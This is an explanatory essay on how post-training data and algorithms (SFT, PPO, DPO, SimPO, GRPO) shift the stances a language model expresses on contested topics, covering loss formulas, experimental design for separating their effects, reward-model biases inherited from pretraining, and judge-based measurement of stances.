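# Separating the effects of data and algorithm on the values a language model learns in post-training

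## The question and the training steps it concerns

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Post-training is all the training that follows, in which developers use data and an algorithm of their choosing to teach the model to answer questions and follow instructions. Post-training can also change the positions the model takes on contested subjects. For example, a model whose answers about immigration were neutral on balance may lean towards supporting it afterwards. The shift could come from the data, the algorithm, or the way the two combine. A developer who wants to undo it needs to know which, in order to decide whether to replace the dataset, the training method, or both.

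Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ask in *Value Drifts* how a model's expressed values form during post-training, and how the training data, the algorithms and the interaction between the two shape those values. They post-train Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on public datasets and on synthetic data whose stance they control, and record the models' stances at checkpoints during training. They use supervised fine-tuning, followed by one of three preference-optimisation methods (PPO, DPO or SimPO).

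Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, vary the data in finer steps. They use eleven mixtures of survey answers, in which the share of examples giving one demographic group's majority opinion ranges from 0% to 100%. They train three pretrained models using five sequences built from supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO.

### From pretrained model to assistant

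A model that has only been pretrained does little besides continue text. Lambert (2025), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts the largest Llama 3.1 base model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3, a post-trained model of the same size, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

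The classic form of post-training has three steps, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), hired labellers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to reproduce them. Next, labellers ranked several model outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a labeller would prefer. Finally, the fine-tuned model generated answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the fine-tuned model towards higher scores.

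Ouyang and colleagues say the procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and they decline to call those preferences "human values".

As Lambert explains, SFT trains the model token by token towards one particular answer, while the later steps train it on whole responses. In the later steps, the model learns which of several responses is better, and so also which kinds to avoid.

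The later steps have changed considerably since 2022. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) traces the field from SFT to PPO and then to DPO and GRPO, which it describes as the gold standard. SFT is also not strictly necessary, since Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, get usable chat models by applying reinforcement learning directly to pretrained models. The value experiments still begin with SFT. Liu and colleagues have a practical reason to do so, because they test their models on multiple-choice questions and SFT teaches a pretrained model to reply with an option number.

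### The five objectives

Each algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, $\theta$, to minimize or maximize some quantity. In the formulas, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives that response to that prompt. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, $\mathcal{D}$ is the training set, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model at the start of the stage. In a preference pair, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one.

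**SFT** minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

This objective makes the answers in the dataset more probable. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and each token contributes its own correction. No term marks any answer as bad. Even this simplest objective has more than one version. Bhatia and colleagues compute the loss only on the response, as above, while Liu and colleagues include the prompt's tokens, so their models are also trained to produce the survey question.

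**PPO** (proximal policy optimisation) needs a reward model $r(x,y)$ first. The usual assumption behind it is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Equal scores mean a coin toss; a lead of 2 points means an 88% chance that the labeller prefers the higher-scoring answer. Training fits the scores to the labellers' actual choices. The language model then maximises

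$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The first term is the average reward of answers the model generates. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$, which is the average of $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over the model's own answers and is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. A larger coefficient $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point. Strictly, PPO is the procedure that optimizes this objective in small, limited steps, but papers on post-training use the name for the whole method.

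**DPO** (direct preference optimisation) drops the reward model and trains on the preference pairs themselves. It rests on a piece of algebra: the PPO objective has a known optimal solution, which makes it possible to write the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. Write $\Delta_\theta(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the change in an answer's log-probability since the stage began. Substituting the expression for the reward into the Bradley–Terry formula then gives the loss

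$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\{\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)\}\big)\Big].$$

The first $\Delta$ measures how much more probable the preferred answer has become, and the second measures the same for the rejected answer. Training widens the gap between them. At the first step the model and its reference are identical, so both changes are zero and every pair has the same loss, $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, regardless of how probable the model already made each answer. The answers normally come from a fixed dataset, so the model doesn't need to generate text during training.

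**SimPO** (simple preference optimisation) also drops the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, write its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right].$$

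Here $|y|$ is the length of a response in tokens, so the loss compares average log-probabilities per token, and a long answer gains nothing from its length alone. The margin $\gamma$ is a positive number that sets how far the preferred answer's score should exceed the other's. Because there is no reference model, $\beta$ no longer ties the model to one and only sets the scale of the comparison. A pair's initial loss therefore depends on the probabilities the model already assigns to its two answers.

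**GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation) is a reinforcement learning method like PPO, but it judges each answer against its siblings. For one prompt the model writes $G$ answers $y_1,\dots,y_G$, and a reward model or a fixed rule gives them rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. Each answer then receives an advantage,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the $G$ rewards and $s_r$ their standard deviation. Suppose that six of eight answers earn 1 and two earn 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the six get an advantage of about +0.58 and the two about −1.73. If all eight earn the same, there is nothing to compare and the prompt contributes no update. The loss, in the version that Liu and colleagues use, is

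$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i |y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\!\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\Big)\right],$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of token $t$ in answer $i$, divided by its probability under the version of the model that wrote the answer. Training makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less so. The clipping, with $\epsilon = 0.2$, removes any gain from pushing a token's probability more than 20% further in the favoured direction before the model writes fresh answers.

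The name GRPO also covers versions that differ in whether they use a reference model. Raheja and Pochhi list GRPO among the methods with a reference model, since the usual version has a KL penalty like PPO's. Liu and colleagues set that penalty's coefficient to zero, so the GRPO in their experiments isn't tied to a reference model, and findings about it may not hold for the usual version.

### What "expressed value" means

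An expressed value is the stance a model takes on a contested topic, averaged over many prompts and many sampled answers. Bhatia and colleagues define it as three averages, one for each stance:

$$v_\theta(T) = \big(\bar{p}_{\text{support}},\ \bar{p}_{\text{neutral}},\ \bar{p}_{\text{oppose}}\big), \qquad \bar{p}_s = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[p(s\mid x,y,T)\big],$$

where $T$ is a topic such as immigration, the average runs over prompts $x$ about it and over answers $y$ that the model samples, and $p(s\mid x,y,T)$ is the probability, according to a separate classifier, that answer $y$ takes stance $s$. The result is three numbers that add up to 1, say 0.6 support, 0.3 neutral and 0.1 oppose. Only prompts that call for a judgement are suitable. "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" is one; a question about the current immigration rate is not.

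Bhatia and colleagues describe values as latent positions that underlie the answers, and they appeal to the economists' idea of revealed preference, in which choices are the evidence for what a person wants. But the formula includes only the answers and a classifier, so a support score of 0.6 could reflect a stable disposition, a habit of phrasing picked up from the training set, or a tendency to agree with whatever the prompt seems to suggest. The score does not show that the model would act on the stance in another task or keep to it when a user argues back.

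Averaging also hides how a model's stance varies between prompts. A model that supports immigration in every answer to half the prompts and opposes it in every answer to the rest gets the same score as one whose answers to each prompt are evenly split between support and opposition. And a "neutral" answer can either weigh both sides or politely decline to discuss the matter.

Liu and colleagues instead count how often the model's multiple-choice answer matches the majority answer of each of two demographic groups. This is also a measure of behaviour, and a change on one measure may not appear on the other. It is still worth knowing whether a model's answers shift, because those answers are what people get when they consult it, even if the question of inner commitment stays open.

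### Why two released models cannot answer the question

Asking the same questions of two public assistants, one trained with DPO and one with PPO, is not enough to show that the algorithm caused any difference in their stances, because their training data may also differ.

The recipes that Lambert collects show why comparing two models trained with different recipes does not isolate the cause of a difference between them. Tülu 3 was trained with SFT on about a million examples, then on about a million preference pairs, then with reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek R1 started from a different base model and a smaller set of worked reasoning examples, went through large-scale reinforcement learning, returned to SFT with about 800,000 samples, and finished with more reinforcement learning. GLM-5 has three reinforcement learning stages, followed by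 a stage that merges several specialist models into one. The developers of the leading commercial assistants have not published the full details. Any two of these models differ in base model, data, algorithm, settings and order of stages all at once. Whichever of these is studied as the cause, there are at least four confounds, which are other differences between the runs that could explain the result.

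Comparing two models trained from the same base doesn't by itself show which part of the training caused a difference between them. Bhaskar and colleagues trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model with GRPO on about 7,000 prompts, having it write out a long chain of reasoning before each answer. Their model averaged 15.6 on three chat benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta built from the same base with a multi-stage pipeline and more than 25 million examples, averaged 10.1. The 5.5-point difference could come from the reasoning, the prompts, the algorithm or the reward model, and comparing only those two models can't show which. So they also trained a third model from the same base with the same set-up but without the reasoning, and it averaged 9.8. The gap between 15.6 and 9.8 is evidence about the effect of reasoning, because reasoning was the only intended difference between those two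 models. The benchmarks measure chat quality, not values, but the same method can be applied to values.

Stage order needs separate care because each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced. Liu and colleagues point out that one therefore cannot separate the last stage's effects from those of earlier stages using a single sequence. They run several sequences, including SFT–DPO–GRPO and SFT–GRPO–DPO.

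### Main effects, interactions and a two-by-two example

A factor is anything an experimenter varies on purpose. The smallest experiment that can address the question has two factors, data and algorithm, with two settings each. The example below gives invented final stance scores for four runs that start from the same model. Scores range from −1 (every answer opposes) to +1 (every answer supports), and the starting model scores 0.

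| | Data favouring opposition | Data favouring support |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Algorithm B | −0.6 | +0.6 |

The main effect of a factor is the change from switching it, averaged over all settings of the other factors. Switching the data from opposition to support raises the score by 0.4 under A and by 1.2 under B, so the main effect of data is 0.8. Switching the algorithm from A to B raises the score by 0.4 on the supporting data and lowers it by 0.4 on the opposing data, so the main effect of the algorithm is zero.

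The algorithm's main effect is zero, even though the algorithm triples every shift in the table. The main effect leaves out the interaction, which is the amount by which the effect of one factor changes with the setting of another. Here the interaction is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 (some textbooks halve this figure), as large as the main effect of data.

The score rises by 0.8 from the top left cell to the bottom right, but how much of that is due to the algorithm depends on the order of the changes. If we switch the data first and the algorithm second, each adds 0.4, so the algorithm accounts for half the increase. If we switch the algorithm first, it lowers the score by 0.4 and the data then raise it by 1.2. Both calculations are correct and use the same four runs. Averaging the algorithm's effect over datasets doesn't settle the question either, because this average, the main effect, depends on which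 datasets are in the experiment. If we replace the opposing dataset with a balanced one that gives both algorithms a score of 0, the main effect of the algorithm goes from zero to +0.2, although neither algorithm has changed.

The question has no single answer because neither algorithm moves the score in a fixed direction by itself. Each multiplies the effect of the data, and one cannot divide a product into a share for each factor, just as one cannot say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. If B had instead finished at +0.1 and +0.5, it would have added 0.3 to A's score on either dataset. The interaction would then be zero, and "0.3 is due to the algorithm" would be a complete answer. Only the full table can distinguish these cases. Someone comparing two released models has roughly the equivalent of the top left and bottom right runs, which are consistent with both.

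If nothing else differed between the rows, the table shows that B moves the model three times as far as A, in whichever direction the data push it. But if the experimenter trained B for three times as many steps, A and B could be the same algorithm and still produce these four numbers.

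## Deciding where the data ends and the algorithm begins

The two-by-two example treated data and algorithm as factors that an experimenter can vary separately, but several parts of a real training run could be assigned to either one. Suppose GRPO moves a model further than SFT does on the same survey questions. The loss function may be the cause, but GRPO also trained on answers that the model wrote itself, while SFT trained on answers from a file. The experimenter has to decide before the first run whether to count the effect of that second difference as an effect of the algorithm, because this determines what the experiment estimates.

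### The parts of a run

Prompts are the easiest part to classify. They count as data because someone chooses them before training under every method discussed here. If two methods train on different prompts, comparing them estimates the combined effect of the method and the prompts.

The data also includes stored answers and the labels that mark one answer as better than another. If both stay the same while the loss changes, the experiment estimates the effect of the loss for that set of answers and labels. However, a human labeller judges only the answers in the dataset, while a reward model fitted to those judgements also scores answers that no human has seen. A method that trains on those scores therefore receives judgements that the labeller never made.

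The model that wrote the answers is part of the data, and it is easy to overlook because its opinions need not be visible in the text. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned small student models on a larger teacher model's answers to common-sense, general-knowledge and maths questions, 5,000 from each of three datasets, none of which asked for an opinion. They used pairs of teachers that leaned towards opposite demographic groups, and the students ended up leaning the same way as their teachers. The gap between the two students was positive for every training sequence, student model and task dataset. Comparing SFT on a large model's answers with GRPO on the trained model's own answers therefore changes both the loss and the model that wrote the data.

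The reward model could count as part of the data or part of the algorithm, because it is a kind of summary of the preference data but only some algorithms need one. If the experimenter counts it as part of the algorithm, "the effect of PPO" includes any stance the reward model introduces. If the experimenter counts it as part of the data, PPO and DPO have trained on different data even when both started from the same preference pairs.

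On-policy samples are the hardest part to classify as data or algorithm. Lambert counts them as data because the model learns from them, while the objective determines how they change it. But the samples are generated during the run and depend on the prompts, the starting model and every update so far, so the algorithm partly produces its own data. A comparison that lets the samples change with the algorithm measures the effect of the whole method as developers use it, which is what someone choosing between DPO and GRPO needs to know. Explaining the difference between methods requires the effect of the loss alone, which can be measured by training every method on the same samples.

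Raheja and Pochhi treat the source of the answers as a separate axis from the preference model and the way a method limits departures from the reference model. They call the three axes orthogonal, but their overview assigns each method one data setting, online for PPO and GRPO and offline for DPO and SimPO. The axes can be separated in principle, but anyone who uses one of these methods in its standard form is also choosing where the answers come from.

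### What "the same data" can mean

SFT trains on single answers, DPO on labelled pairs and GRPO on scored samples, so a claim that all three used the same data could mean that they used the same prompts, the same answers, or the same information about which answers to favour.

Liu and colleagues keep the prompts and the number of examples fixed, but each method uses the mixture proportion $p$ differently. For example, their corpus on political party has 2,500 examples built from reworded survey questions, and $p$ could be set to 0.3 for the Democratic majority's answer.

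- For SFT, 750 examples have the Democratic answer as their target, and 1,750 have the Republican answer.
- For DPO, all 2,500 examples contain both answers. The Democratic answer is the preferred one in 750 and the rejected one in the rest.
- For GRPO, there are no stored answers. Each time a prompt comes up, a random draw makes the Democratic answer the target with probability 0.3, and the reward rule scores all eight of the model's answers against that one target. A wrong option earns 0. The right option earns between 0.7 and 1, depending on how closely the text matches.

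The prompts are therefore the same, but the answers are only partly the same, and the information differs in ways that could affect the result.

DPO trains on both answers in a pair, while SFT trains on only one. At $p=1$, the Republican answer is therefore the rejected answer in every DPO pair but is never an SFT target. On a question with two options, the rejected answer adds no information, because the SFT target already identifies the answer to avoid. The survey questions have up to five options, however, and when there are more than two, the DPO label adds information by identifying which answer to move away from. Raising the probability of an SFT target must lower the total probability of the other options, since the probabilities sum to 1. But the DPO loss compares only the two answers in the pair, so a third option can gain probability without increasing the loss.

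The results give weak evidence for this explanation. After SFT alone, Qwen3-8B-Base never gave an answer other than the two groups' majority answers on the education questions covered by training. After SFT and then DPO, it did so 8.5% of the time, averaged over the eleven mixtures. The evidence is weak because this figure varied widely between mixtures and was only about 2% for the other two base models.

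GRPO also redraws its targets on every pass, whereas SFT repeats the same ones. With 25 rewordings of each survey question and three passes, GRPO makes 75 draws per question. At $p=0.3$, the share of Democratic targets for a single question will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, although the error over the whole corpus is about half a point. A more serious difference is that SFT trains the model on the target's text, while GRPO never shows it to the model. If all eight of the GRPO model's answers choose the wrong option, all eight earn zero, and the update carries no information about which option was the target.

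Liu and colleagues match the prompts and the intended proportion. Their comparison therefore estimates the combined effect of a loss and the way its training data usually represents that proportion. This is a sensible choice for a study of opinion mixtures, but it can't show that two losses treat identical training signals differently. To match the answers instead, an experimenter could train SFT on the preferred answers from the DPO pairs, but the rejected answers would then go unused. Since SFT and DPO can't be given exactly the same data, a write-up should say whether it matched the prompts, the intended proportion or the answers.

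### On-policy sampling as a third factor

Ordinary DPO and ordinary GRPO differ in both the loss and the source of the answers. Separating the effects of these two differences takes four runs, one for each combination of loss and answer source, all using the same starting model and the same rule for judging answers.

| | Answers stored before training | Answers the model writes during training |
|---|---|---|
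| **DPO loss** | Ordinary DPO | Sample answers, label a pair, update, repeat |
| **GRPO loss** | Score a stored group of answers | Ordinary GRPO |

Comparing results across a row shows the effect of self-written answers under one loss, and comparing them down a column shows the effect of the loss on one kind of answer.

The bottom left cell is hard to fill. If the starting model wrote all the answers, GRPO's 20% clipping limit covers the whole run instead of a few updates. The run then stalls early unless the experimenter loosens the clipping, which changes the loss. The top right cell is much easier to fill. Raheja and Pochhi describe an iterative form of DPO that alternates between generating new pairs with the current model and training on them. With the survey questions, the experimenter could sample eight answers, draw a target with probability $p$ as GRPO does, and pair an answer that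 matches the target with one that doesn't. Liu and colleagues found that the sequences ending in GRPO exaggerated the corpus's imbalance least. Such a run would help show whether the loss or the self-written answers caused this.

Researchers have done experiments of this type for skills. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, asked why reinforcement learning damages a model's existing abilities less than SFT does. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on chemistry questions with four objectives, chosen to separate the source of the answers from the use of wrong answers as negative examples:

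| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers from an outside source** | SFT | SimPO |
| **The model's own answers** | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the current model, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes on them. The experiment compared each method's accuracy on chemistry with its accuracy on unrelated benchmarks. 1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like SFT, so the source of the answers mattered and the negative examples mattered little. The comparison between 1–0 Reinforce and SFT is cleaner than the one between GRPO and SimPO, because 1–0 Reinforce and SFT both just make correct answers more probable, while GRPO and SimPO differ in their loss as well as in the source of their answers.

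They also ran the test in the other direction by giving SFT better data. In a toy task, a small network had to label images of digits as even or odd, and any even digit was an acceptable label for an even image, so there were many correct ways to label the images. The researchers calculated which correct labelling would keep the network closest to its starting point, measured by KL divergence, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's balance between learning and forgetting. In both cases, changing the training data was enough to give SFT the supposed advantage of reinforcement learning.

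In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with more tasks and larger models. Their ordinary SFT uses correct answers written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. REINFORCE is an older reinforcement learning method that, unlike GRPO, doesn't compare each answer's reward with the group's. In the table, the first figure is the gain in accuracy on the trained task and the second is the average loss on other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

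| | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B Instruct** | | | |
| Following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct** | | | |
| Following instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| General knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
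| Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

A method in such a table may forget little because it learned little. This could be true of REINFORCE on instruction following with Qwen, where it gained only 5.7 points. The arithmetic puzzles with Qwen are a better test because SFT and REINFORCE gained about the same there. SFT lost 29.2 points elsewhere, while REINFORCE lost none.

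Chen and colleagues also tested whether the KL penalty was preventing forgetting. They ran GRPO with and without it, and the trade-off between gains on the target task and forgetting was similar in every case except Llama on instruction following. They then kept the SFT loss and changed which model wrote the training answers. Answers from the starting model, filtered for correctness, still caused severe forgetting. When the model being trained wrote a new set at the start of every epoch (one pass over the prompts), forgetting was mild or absent, and target accuracy was at least as high as with ordinary SFT. They tested this variant only on Qwen models and on two of the tasks, but the result suggests that an experiment should record how old the samples are, because "written by the model itself" describes both the runs with severe forgetting and those with little or none.

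The two groups disagree about the mechanism. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that forgetting follows from how far the model moves from its starting point on the new task, again measured by KL divergence. A curve fitted to predict forgetting from that distance explains 96% of the variance in the toy task and 71% in the language models. Chen and colleagues report that the relationship does not always hold in their experiments.

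They offer a different account, in which SFT and reinforcement learning minimise the KL divergence in opposite directions. SFT averages over the target's answers, so the model is penalised heavily for giving any of them a low probability and must spread its probability to cover them all. Reinforcement learning averages over the model's own answers and can move one part of the distribution while leaving the rest unchanged. In a simulation with bell curves, reinforcement learning preserved more old knowledge than SFT only if the starting model already had two separate peaks, one for old knowledge and one near the new task. When the starting model had a single peak, SFT lost slightly less old knowledge (0.64, against 0.70 for reinforcement learning, on a scale from 0 to 1). The benefit of on-policy data may therefore depend on the starting model as well.

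Both groups measured skill and forgetting, not expressed values. The closest either came was two safety datasets, whose results Chen and colleagues averaged with those of the other tasks. Forgetting also differs from learning a stance. If a developer trains a model on chemistry and its answers about immigration shift as a side effect, these experiments give some reason to expect a smaller shift when the training is on-policy. They provide little evidence about a run whose reward targets the answers on immigration, as in Liu and colleagues' study.

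### Stances the model almost never samples

Self-written answers come with a limit that stored answers don't have. A reward can strengthen a stance only if the model produces it at least occasionally. If the model takes a stance with probability $q$ and writes $G$ answers per prompt, the chance that the stance appears at least once in the group is

$$1-(1-q)^G.$$

For $G=8$ and $q=0.01$ this is about 8%, and for $q=0.001$ it is 0.8%. Repetition raises these chances. With 75 groups per survey question, as in Liu and colleagues' set-up, a model writes 600 answers to each question, so a stance with $q=0.001$ has a 45% chance of appearing at least once, and one with $q=0.0001$ has a 6% chance. These figures assume that $q$ stays constant, but training on the opposite stance would lower it further.

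The same limit applies when a developer repeatedly lets a model write several answers, has a judge keep the best, and fine-tunes the model on those. Let $z$ be the stance score of an answer, and let $w$ be 1 if the judge keeps the answer and 0 if not. Then

$$\bar z_{\text{kept}}-\bar z_{\text{all}}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}.$$

The left side is the push that selection gives to the stance in one round. The covariance is zero if the judge's choices are unrelated to the stance or if all the answers have the same score. Suppose two of eight answers support a policy (score 1), six don't (score 0), and the judge keeps the two supporting ones. The average rises from 0.25 to 1, a push of 0.75. If fine-tuning fully succeeds, every answer in the next round supports the policy and the push is zero. Replacing the judge with one that prefers opposition would then change nothing, because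 there would be no opposing answers to keep unless another source supplied them.

Liu and colleagues took eleven versions of each base model, with leanings from almost wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic, and tried to bring them back to equal agreement with both parties. A second round of SFT achieved this for all eleven, with mixtures between 0.4 and 0.6. SFT can do this because it supplies the answers that the model has stopped giving. With SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO, no mixture restored the balance for 4 of the 11 Llama versions, 5 of the Qwen versions and 8 of the OLMo versions. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO leaves the model so confident in its answers that GRPO has few differing samples to compare.

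That can't explain every failure. When GRPO came before DPO, 7 of the Qwen versions and 3 of the Llama versions also failed to reach equal agreement, even though the final stage, DPO, doesn't sample. A direct test of the explanation would be to count how often each version gives the minority answer before GRPO begins, and check whether the versions with the lowest counts are the ones that GRPO fails to shift. Another test would be to add a few stored minority answers to the GRPO groups and see whether those versions then shift.

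### Values that the reward model brings with it

Developers usually make a reward model by replacing an existing language model's output layer with one that gives a score. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that the scores still partly reflect the original model.

Researchers asked reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave every token in its vocabulary as an answer. They then used a word list from psychology to compare words about agency (success, skill, freedom) with words about communion (love, family, friendship). Across ten leading public reward models and 54 versions of the question, models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than models built on Google's Gemma did. The pattern reversed when the question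 was about the worst thing. The difference was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

Public reward models differ in their training data, so this comparison has the same weakness as comparing two released assistants. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own, starting from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B, with identical preference pairs and settings. The gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models was widest at the start, narrowed for about the first third of a run on some 77,000 pairs, and never closed. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to reduce the gap substantially, and the choice between two preference datasets made little difference. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both of the others even after 100,000 pairs. The split also appeared in the word probabilities of the pretrained Llama and Gemma models,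 before any instruction training, so the preference data can't have created it.

These experiments measure reward scores for single words. The scores could plausibly affect the stance of a model trained on them, since PPO pushes the model towards whatever scores highest, but the experiments don't measure how large that effect would be. Agency and communion are also very different from positions on immigration.

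A comparison of PPO and DPO on the same preference pairs may measure more than the effect of the algorithm. DPO uses the pairs and the model being trained, but PPO also depends on what the reward model kept from its own pretraining. Building the reward model from the same base as the trained model would avoid introducing a second model family, but the base's own leanings would still affect the scores. A more informative experiment would train two reward models from different bases on the same pairs and run PPO with each. The difference between those two runs estimates how much the reward model's base contributes, and the experimenter can compare it with the difference between PPO and DPO.

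Before any PPO run, experimenters can do a check that takes less compute, which is to score matched answers that support and oppose the same position and see whether reward models fitted to the same pairs disagree about them. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring option numbers with a fixed rule. That works for a survey question with listed options, but no such rule exists for an essay on whether to restrict immigration, so the experimenter needs a judge, which will have its own leanings.

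## Measuring the values a model expresses

To measure the values a model expresses, an experimenter has to choose questions, collect the model's answers and convert each answer into a number. Both the free-text method of Bhatia and colleagues and the multiple-choice method of Liu and colleagues can show a difference between two algorithms that had the same effect, or miss a real difference.

### Free-text answers and a judge model

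Bhatia and colleagues start from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts from people in 75 countries on value-related subjects. Many prompts are purely factual and some aren't questions, so the researchers build a smaller test set, V-PRISM, and score models on that.

1. GPT-4o rewords each prompt as a question.
2. A clustering program sorts the questions by meaning into 22 groups. The researchers keep 11 topics on which people clearly hold different values, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty.
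3. GPT-4o removes questions that don't raise a value-based issue with several perspectives. A random draw of 50 per topic gives 550 questions.
4. The model under study writes five answers to each question, at a sampling temperature of 0.7 (a moderate amount of randomness) and with at most 256 tokens each.
5. GPT-4o, now acting as the judge, reads the question, the answer and the topic, and labels the answer as support, neutral or oppose. The researchers record the probability it gives to each label.
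6. They average these probabilities over the five answers and then over the 50 questions, which gives three numbers per topic.

Repeating steps 4 to 6 at checkpoints during training shows how the numbers change. Drift magnitude is the change in the score for stance $s$ on topic $T$ between checkpoints $t$ and $t'$:

$$M_s(t,t') = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s.$$

Drift time is the fraction of the training steps the model needs to come close to the highest or lowest score it reaches for that stance:

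$$\eta_s(t,t') = \frac{\eta^{\text{ext}}}{\eta^{\text{total}}}.$$

Here $\eta^{\text{total}}$ is the number of steps between the two checkpoints, and $\eta^{\text{ext}}$ is the number needed to get within the 95% confidence interval of the extreme score. For example, when Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and a chatbot, its neutral score on immigration rose by 0.38 with a drift time of 0.09. They saved a checkpoint every 500 steps in a run of about 6,000, so 0.09 is roughly the first saved checkpoint, and the change could have finished earlier.

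Drift time means little when there is hardly any drift. In one PPO run, the support score changed by 0.00 on racism, immigration and the death penalty, yet the drift times were 0.23, 0.34 and 1.00. These times probably reflect when random fluctuations peaked. A noisier measure also tends to give shorter drift times, because a wider confidence interval is easier to reach. If a score rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and then falls back to 0.3, its drift magnitude is zero, but its drift time describes the rise. Plotting the whole curve avoids these problems.

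### Checking the judge

Two of the researchers checked GPT-4o's classifications of 100 answers and agreed with 92% of them. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify 25,000 answers. Its label matched GPT-4o's in 93.38% of cases, and the two models' probabilities had a correlation of 0.89.

This is good evidence that the judge is usually right, but comparing algorithms also requires the judge to make errors about equally often for each one. Suppose two models trained with different algorithms both support a policy in 60% of their answers, but one writes bluntly and the other hedges. If the judge mislabels 2% of the blunt model's supporting answers as neutral and 20% of the hedging model's, the measured support scores are 0.59 and 0.48. That is an apparent algorithm effect of 0.11, even though the judge is right about 93% of the time overall. A second judge model wouldn't reveal the problem if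 it also read hedged support as neutral. Human labellers could reveal it if they labelled equal numbers of answers from each algorithm without seeing the judge's label or knowing which algorithm produced the answer.

The 256-token limit could have a similar effect. If one algorithm makes answers longer, the limit will cut off more of them before they reach a conclusion, and the judge may label them neutral.

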